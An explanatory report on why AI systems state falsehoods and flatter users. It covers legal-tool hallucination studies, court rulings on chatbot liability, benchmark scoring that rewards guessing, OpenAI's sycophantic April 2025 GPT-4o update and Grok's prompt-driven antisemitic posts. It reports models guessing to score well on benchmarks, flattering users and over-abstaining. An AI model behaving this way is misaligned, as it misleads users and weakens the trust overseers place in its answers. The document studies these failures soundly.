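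*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims in spring 2024. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not later select only the ones the tools got wrong. Some questions came from bar exam preparation, and others concerned overturned rulings or rested on a false premise. They put the questions to three commercial tools with retrieval and to GPT-4 without it, then graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims.

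| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Refusals and answers without sources | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated answers | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinations involving a poor search | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving a source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |

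The last three rows overlap because a hallucination can have several causes. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but Ask Practical Law AI did so largely by not answering. The answers that it and the Westlaw tool did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

The causes match the ways a chatbot can get the fare question wrong. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. It also presented a rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited the case that had overturned it. The Westlaw tool found a relevant ruling but reported a defendant's statement as the court's finding. An answer can contain any of these errors even if its citations are real and linked, as LexisNexis promises.

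The Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software hid citations to overturned cases but left in the claims that rested on them. If so, this safeguard made errors harder to spot by removing a lawyer's best clue that something was wrong.

The team deliberately chose difficult questions, so the percentages do not show how often the tools failed in everyday use, and the models behind them are now old. A more recent test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), gave three legal tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers 200 questions on US law. Accuracy made up half of the score. LawNext (2025) reports that all four AI products scored within four points of one another. According to Fortune (2025), they all beat the average lawyer, even though the lawyers could use digital search tools.

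This is good evidence that AI legal research has become useful, but weaker evidence about retrieval, because the test compared finished products and did not isolate what retrieval contributed to their scores. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* also notes that the market leaders were missing, so the results cannot show whether the tools from the Stanford test have improved. Lawyers can also open a cited case and check it, whereas most airline customers will accept the answer without checking.

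### Who is liable for a chatbot's statements

Courts in Germany have since reached conclusions similar to Rivers's. In a 2026 case before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, a cosmetic practice's chatbot had described its two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine, although neither held a specialist qualification. According to the law firm Härting, after a complaint the practice switched the chatbot off and adjusted it to answer such questions neutrally, but refused to sign a formal promise not to repeat the claims. The court prohibited the claims anyway. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, whatever data had gone into it. The court allowed a further appeal.

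A Munich court went further in May 2026, in a case about Google's AI search summaries, which had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and held the company directly liable (LG München I, 2026). It rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the answers, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). PPC Land reports that the court also found claims in the summaries that appeared in no source, so linking to real web pages was no defence.

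Regulators and legislators have taken a similar position. Under the UK Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is as responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The CMA advises businesses to test agents before release, have people review them regularly and correct errors quickly. Breaches of consumer law can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A 2025 California law bars companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that the harm was not foreseeable.

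DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability, under which a company is liable for a false statement even if it took reasonable care. *Moffatt* is not an example of strict liability, because Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. An airline with records of its tests, source checks and corrections could at least argue that it had taken such care.

That kind of argument succeeded in China. In June 2025, a user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang produced evidence that the campus did not exist, the chatbot promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, Sixth Tone reports. Liang sued there and lost. According to Song and Wang, the court found that the developer had met its duty of care by using the industry's common accuracy measures and warning users about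 errors.

The outcomes differed partly because of who provided the answer and what it was about. Liang's chatbot was answering a question about a university its developer did not run, and the developer could not have checked every such fact in advance. Air Canada sets its own refund rules and could have had an employee write the answer. The Munich publishers did not use the summaries about them, so a warning to users would have done little to protect them.

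## Why models invent answers, and whether training can stop it

Developers can't write approved answers in advance to everything people ask a general chatbot, so much depends on whether they can train the model to stop inventing answers. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech examined this question in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025. In one example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

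One explanation is that pretraining makes a model likely to invent some facts, and the usual tests then reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised this argument and added experiments on newer models.

### Facts that appear only once

Writing a true answer is at least as hard as recognising one. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues define a sorting task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the texts in it are true statements of the kind found in the training data, and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can do the sorting because it gives every text a probability. The proof treats a text as valid if its probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The following bound then holds for a base model:

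error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts / number of possible errors) − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes something false, and the misclassification rate is how often it sorts a text wrongly. The next term is small when a question has many wrong answers. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about 0.005.

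The last term, δ, measures poor *calibration*. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance. δ is the gap between how often the model writes texts it rates above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it improves the model's predictions, and correcting too much or too little total probability on these texts would improve them.

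If the training data never mention a person's birthday, the model has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it sorts right dates from wrong ones no better than chance. With a misclassification rate of one half, the bound puts the error rate close to 100%. The model could avoid this by writing "I don't know", but a calibrated model does so only as often as the training text does, and people who write about a birthday usually know the date.

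Developers cannot list the facts that are missing from the training data, but a method due to Alan Turing estimates how many there are. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of training examples that are the only one to state their fact, called the *singleton rate*, estimates how often the model will face a fact it has never seen. For N training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability:

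error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / (number of possible errors) − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

With a billion examples about birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms are about 0.005 each. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore give a false date at least 19% of the time, even if every training example were true. The errors come from birthdays the model never saw, because it may have memorised the ones it saw once and can get those right.

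The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. It doesn't predict errors about national capitals, which appear many times in the training data, and models rarely make such errors. It also doesn't explain invented book and article titles, a notorious kind of hallucination, because most publications appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

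A better model can avoid some errors of this second kind. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, partly because models process tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

### Why guessing pays in tests

Post-training could teach a model to write "I don't know" when it is unsure. According to OpenAI, several post-training methods reduce hallucination, especially the repetition of common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But developers compare models on public benchmarks, most of which count only correct answers. A guess has some chance of earning a point on these tests and "I don't know" has none, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

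Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a 10-point scale. "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing hallucinations can score 5 or 6.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made almost four times as many errors.

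GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have answered incorrectly. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, it answered almost every question and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Only about 9% of its additional answers were correct.

### A score that makes abstaining worthwhile

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

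p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. (The 2025 version misprints this penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.)

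Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also suggest stating the penalty in the question, because the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people an elevator can carry.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that the main benchmarks penalise wrong answers more than abstentions, instead of leaving hallucination to specialised tests. Developers can use one small test to stop a model from starting too many answers with "Certainly", because that change hardly affects its other scores. But a model that abstains loses points on nearly every benchmark that counts only correct answers.

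A February 2026 experiment with four models shows what developers give up when they reduce errors. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then checked whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. The table gives approximate results before and after this check, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
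| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. When scoring included a stated penalty for wrong answers, the check improved every model's score.

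The check is a product-level measure. It takes three calls to the model instead of one, and it misses any error the model makes twice.

Telling the models about the penalty made them abstain more often even without the check. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Several researchers have argued that no amount of training can eliminate hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023) explicitly reject this reading of their paper, although its title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, suggests it. They assume that every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday. They also assume that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others, and that the model writes without a prompt.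 Under these conditions, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least close to the share of facts that appear only once in training.

The result depends on calibration, which post-training can change. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure of a birthday uses that phrase far more often than it appears in the training text. This makes it a poorly calibrated predictor of text, but its decisions about when to answer may still closely match its chance of being right. OpenAI calls this match *behavioral calibration*, and testers can check it by comparing a model's accuracy and errors at different confidence thresholds.

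*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a broader claim that does not depend on calibration. It assumes only that the model is a computable function and that another computable function gives the correct answer to every question. No model can learn all computable functions, so any model used as a general problem solver will get something wrong. A common way to prove such results is the *diagonal argument*. One lists all the models, then defines the correct answers to differ from the first model's reply to question 1, the second model's reply to question 2, and so on. As a result, every model on the list makes at least one error.

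Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination. By that definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever an answer exists, so their theorem does not show that a model must state falsehoods. It also does not show how often a model will fail on the questions people ask. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that some failures are unavoidable but argue that they can be rare enough not to matter, and that the theorems cannot explain the hallucinations seen in practice.

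Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, concludes from the theorem that models cannot eliminate their own hallucinations and so need outside help, such as retrieval or human review. Both may well be useful, but the theorem is a weak argument for retrieval. A model connected to a fixed collection of documents is still a computable function, so the theorem applies to the combination too.

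OpenAI gives a simple example of a system that never states a falsehood: a calculator combined with a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorems don't rule out such a system, but few people would want it as an assistant. OpenAI also cites theoretical work finding that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

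Training alone is unlikely to reduce a model's error rate to exactly zero. As Kalai and Vempala point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability will occasionally write a false one. Training can make false text very improbable, so the practical question is how much a system can answer at an acceptable error rate.

### How often current models are wrong

Models have improved quickly on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' independent test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule above with a penalty of 1. The best models scored only slightly above zero when the test began in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 67.

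The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. The table includes three models from May 2026, with figures from CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, and two later models. The remaining figures are approximate and were calculated from the published scores by subtraction or division.

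| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 20% | 33% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

In May, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but only the fourth-highest net score, because it usually guessed when it did not know. Claude Opus 4.7 knew less and declined about a third of the questions. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the share of wrong answers halved while the share of partial or missing answers stayed the same, so the newer model seems to have improved by knowing more, not by declining more. When Fable 5.2 does not know an answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. (The comparison over time is rough, because Artificial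 Analysis made the test harder in October 2026 by removing questions that had become too easy.)

Google's Gemini 4 models are much more cautious. Two versions, Carbon and Argon, had hallucination rates of 4%, so they answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. Neither had one of the three highest net scores, which means they answered no more than about two thirds of the questions correctly. A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. In an earlier round, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

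Which model is best depends on the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43 points per 100 questions. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to t = 0.9, it would score −29, lower than the zero it would get by declining every question. A model with Gemini 4's hallucination rate would stay above zero at that penalty as long as it answered more than about 27% of the questions correctly. Fable 5.2 might have declined more often if the test instructions had stated such a high penalty.

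Other tests give very different rates because they use different questions. On a difficult benchmark by Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 53.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 60%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Larger models hallucinated less often, with GPT-5 at 71.8% and the small GPT-5-nano at 85.1%.

Search gives a model facts that its weights lack, but it does not remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing convincing, a model tested only on correct answers still scores better by guessing than by admitting failure. The legal research tools in the Stanford study hallucinated despite using retrieval. OpenAI points out that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

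Models also make mistakes on questions they can usually answer. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. The average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and similar questions. Most of the wrong answers involved images, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Since these errors don't come from missing facts, a model would have to notice its own unreliability to abstain.

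### Training a model to abstain

A developer could use the scoring rule as a reward in post-training. Suppose a model answers one question ten times and is right six times. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the model averages −0.6 points per attempt. "I don't know" earns 0, so the training algorithm makes that response more likely. The developer hopes the model will then abstain on other questions where it is equally unsure.

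This can only work if the model has some internal sign of when it is likely to be wrong. OpenAI cites evidence of such a sign in the model's answers to further questions and in its internal activations. The paper also cites work by Damani and colleagues (2025) on training models to reason about their uncertainty.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that developers can change how often a model abstains. The hallucination rate of Google's models on Artificial Analysis's test fell from 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4% for the two Gemini 4 versions. Training is the most likely cause, but a check that runs before the answer appears could also explain the scores. The scores also don't show whether Gemini 4 declines questions it could have answered. To find out, testers could tell it to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. If many of the extra answers were right, the model would be too cautious.

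Teaching a model the missing facts is less promising. In an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucination at first but later increased it.

The choice of reward can also undo the benefit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about benchmarks but gives equal attention to the reward models that score answers automatically in post-training. If a reward model gives higher scores to long, confident answers, training will produce more detailed inventions, and changing the leaderboards would not correct this. It also would not correct a related problem that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in tests graded by language models, which sometimes accept long wrong answers.

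The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* remarks that the 2025 paper's central idea isn't new, and the paper says that others had already noticed the problem with right-or-wrong grading. Its more original contributions are the link between generating and classifying, and the proposal to state penalties inside the main benchmarks.

More seriously, the experiments do not test the claim about developers. They show that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting the consistency check, but not that new scores would lead developers to train better models. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so the incentive to guess is evidently not decisive. It may still matter a good deal when two models are otherwise close.

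Kalai and colleagues concede that the proposed tests also differ from ordinary use, because people rarely say how confident they want an answer to be. People expect a chatbot to be more careful about a drug dose than about a film, without having to specify a penalty for errors. A model that abstains well when told the stakes may still misjudge them when it has to infer them. Grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" also leaves out much of what a careful person would do, such as giving the year of an event but not the day, or asking what the question means.

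## OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Rewarding a model for users' approval can encourage it to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software developer, found the first post thin but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

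### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and so did not announce it, but users noticed. Many shared screenshots of fawning replies, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, and one complained on OpenAI's forum that the model called people brilliant, visionary or even divine.

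OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects quickly. This product-level measure left the weights that produced the flattery in use. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The switch took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

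### What changed in training

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, staff test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model. The last stage, reinforcement learning, favours the replies that score highest on several *reward signals*, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

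The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment, and its posts don't describe any experiment that removed one change at a time.

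Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while predicted user approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 30% of the total reward, the candid reply scores higher, 0.71 to 0.62. At 45%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.68 to 0.665. Three changes that each moved 15% of the weight to approval would therefore each pass when tested alone but fail together. Even this narrow margin would push the model toward flattery, because training repeats the comparison many times.

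Users' immediate approval is a particularly poor guide to a reply's value when that value shows only later. A user can give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises their business plan, then lose money on the plan a year later. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

The update did well on OpenAI's test sets for mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but also with high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it and the company was already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

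Experienced staff also talked with the model before release. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Finally, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. The small group seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

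The A/B test was a weak check for flattery because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up data as the training. If a model has learned to win approval by flattering people, a test of approval will count the flattery as an improvement. More participants would not have helped, because even with 100,000 rated replies for each version, when a rise in thumbs-up from 80% to 81% is very unlikely to be chance, the rise doesn't show whether the replies deserved the extra approval. To detect flattery, a test would have to include cases where the right reply is unwelcome, such as a flawed plan that the user is proud of.

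### Where models learn to agree

Researchers had described the mechanism well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

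To find out whether human ratings encouraged this, the team took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset in which people had chosen the better reply in each pair. A language model labeled the replies for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

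The team then examined Claude 2's preference model, which was used in training to predict which reply people would choose. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed a user's misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering reply did 45% of the time. People comparing such replies also judged them less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more ratings from non-experts may not solve the problem.

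Later work suggests that ratings are only part of the cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) compared three small open models before and after *preference training*, the stage that uses choices between replies. They used copies that the developers had released from each stage of training. On three sycophancy tests, the models' scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The example conversations from the preceding stage were a more likely source, because there were far more of them and they included the most sycophantic datasets.

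This does not contradict OpenAI's account. Yang and colleagues studied where a model's ordinary level of sycophancy comes from, whereas OpenAI had added a new reward to a finished product. The effect of a reward also depends on who gives it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, compared three collections of human choices, separating cases where agreement was appropriate from cases where it was not. The overall preference for agreement was weak. But when users of a public site that compares chatbots made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, they chose the more agreeable reply 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Among paid annotators in five countries, the difference was about −2 points. Of the three collections, the public site's is probably the most similar to feedback from ChatGPT's thumbs-up button.

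Automated graders can introduce the same bias. The Meta team asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". The team then trained copies of a small Llama model with graders that either emphasised a value or favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the others. Emphasising the value led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values tested, but the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they tested 20 random values, emphasising some led to more inappropriate agreement and emphasising others led to less.

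### How flattery affects users

The strongest evidence of harm comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour, and the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

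The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those whose behaviour it endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated the replies as better and were 13% more inclined to return to the model. In another experiment, with imagined conflicts, the effect was similar whether participants believed the reply came from an AI or from a person.

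These results compare a flattering adviser with a critical one, but not with having no adviser. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group without AI. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary model, chatted with one instructed to flatter more, or decided alone.

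The ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Its advice still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because even slanted advice contained useful facts and objections. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that such advice would drive these people further apart. With the more flattering model, choices no longer moved closer together, but they did not move significantly further apart than without AI.

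The two studies also seem to conflict on what users want, perhaps because users like a fair amount of agreement but dislike more than that. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra flattery slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary model, which was already flattering. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the alternative was a model that disapproved of what people had done. Neither study covers months of use or people in crisis, for whom a model's agreement can be much more dangerous.

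### Staged release, comparison and rollback

OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

- Treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good.
- Add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve the other tests of behaviour.
- Give more weight to the impressions of people who have talked with the model.
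- Sometimes offer a new version first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The first change probably matters most. In April, OpenAI had no formal rule for blocking a release over testers' doubts, so it could override them when the numbers were favourable. Under the new rule, such doubts can block a release, but OpenAI did not say how strong they must be.

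The volunteer phase is one form of gradual or *staged release*. A company might send 1% of conversations to the new model for several days, then 5%, then 25%, pausing at each step to compare the two versions. For a product with 500 million weekly users, 1% is about 5 million people. If OpenAI had paused at 1% over the same weekend, it might have seen the same complaints with a hundredth of the exposure. Slow release also delays improvements and security fixes, and a small group may miss a problem that builds up over months.

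The comparison must also include measures that the training did not optimise. For sycophancy, these could be the share of flawed plans that the model criticises, or users' opinions of its advice a month later.

A *rollback* returns users to an earlier version. It is quick only if the company has kept the old weights, the matching system prompt and the surrounding software, and has enough computers available to run them. Rollback is especially valuable for language models because it works even if nobody understands the fault. But it doesn't fix the model. OpenAI's users got back a GPT-4o that was less sycophantic than the April update, but GPT-4o was among the models that Cheng and colleagues found to side with users too readily.

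### Grok's system prompt

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show that a product can change just as abruptly without any new training. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish the prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor the bot around the clock.

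In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI traced this to an update to the software around the model. The update had been live for 16 hours and had added instructions not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI removed those instructions. A few sentences in a prompt can affect every conversation within minutes, so prompt changes need the same tests, staged release and rollback plan as new weights, including emergency corrections such as OpenAI's Sunday-night edit.

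### Whether training has removed sycophancy

OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, specifically to be less sycophantic. According to the system card, the report on tests and risks that OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On OpenAI's test, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In a sample of real conversations, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

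Independent measurements from 2026 are more mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, 3,298 messages that invited unwarranted agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, and some Claude models were close to zero. This range suggests that developers can train a model to resist such messages, but that not all have done so.

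The same test showed that user profiles can bring the flaw back. Many assistants store a short profile of each user and place it in the prompt. When the team added a matching profile just before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made no clear difference overall. A company could therefore reduce sycophancy by leaving the profile out when a user asks for a factual check or a second opinion. The profiles were synthetic, so the figures don't show how often this happens in practice.

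Models have improved little on a broader measure. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend after 2024. This slant is milder than the April update's flattery, and some of it may be reasonable, since a person who mentions a preference may want help acting on it. Explicit praise for bad ideas seems easier to train away than a tendency to start from the user's point of view.

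Researchers have tried several ways to reduce sycophancy, and each can have side effects. One is to train the model on examples in which a user states an opinion but the correct answer does not depend on it. Yang and colleagues' results suggest starting earlier, by removing sycophantic examples from the conversations that first teach a model to be an assistant. Another way is to change the reward. Sharma and colleagues did this simply by placing a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the preference model scored. When they used the new scores to choose among many candidate replies, the selected replies were less sycophantic, though still worse than those picked by an ideal grader that always preferred the truth.

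A more experimental method, *steering*, changes the model's internal activity while it runs. Yang and colleagues gave each model pairs of texts that were identical except for the last letter, which either agreed or disagreed with the user. They used the differences in internal activity to calculate a direction associated with sycophancy. Adding this direction to the model's activity made it more sycophantic, and subtracting it made it less so. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that subtracting similar directions could also make a model less capable in general.

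A model can also learn to object too much. A model trained never to yield will defend its mistakes even when a user correctly points them out. Sycophancy scores can hide this problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main measure counts unwarranted agreement but not unwarranted disagreement, so a model that disputed everything would get a perfect score.

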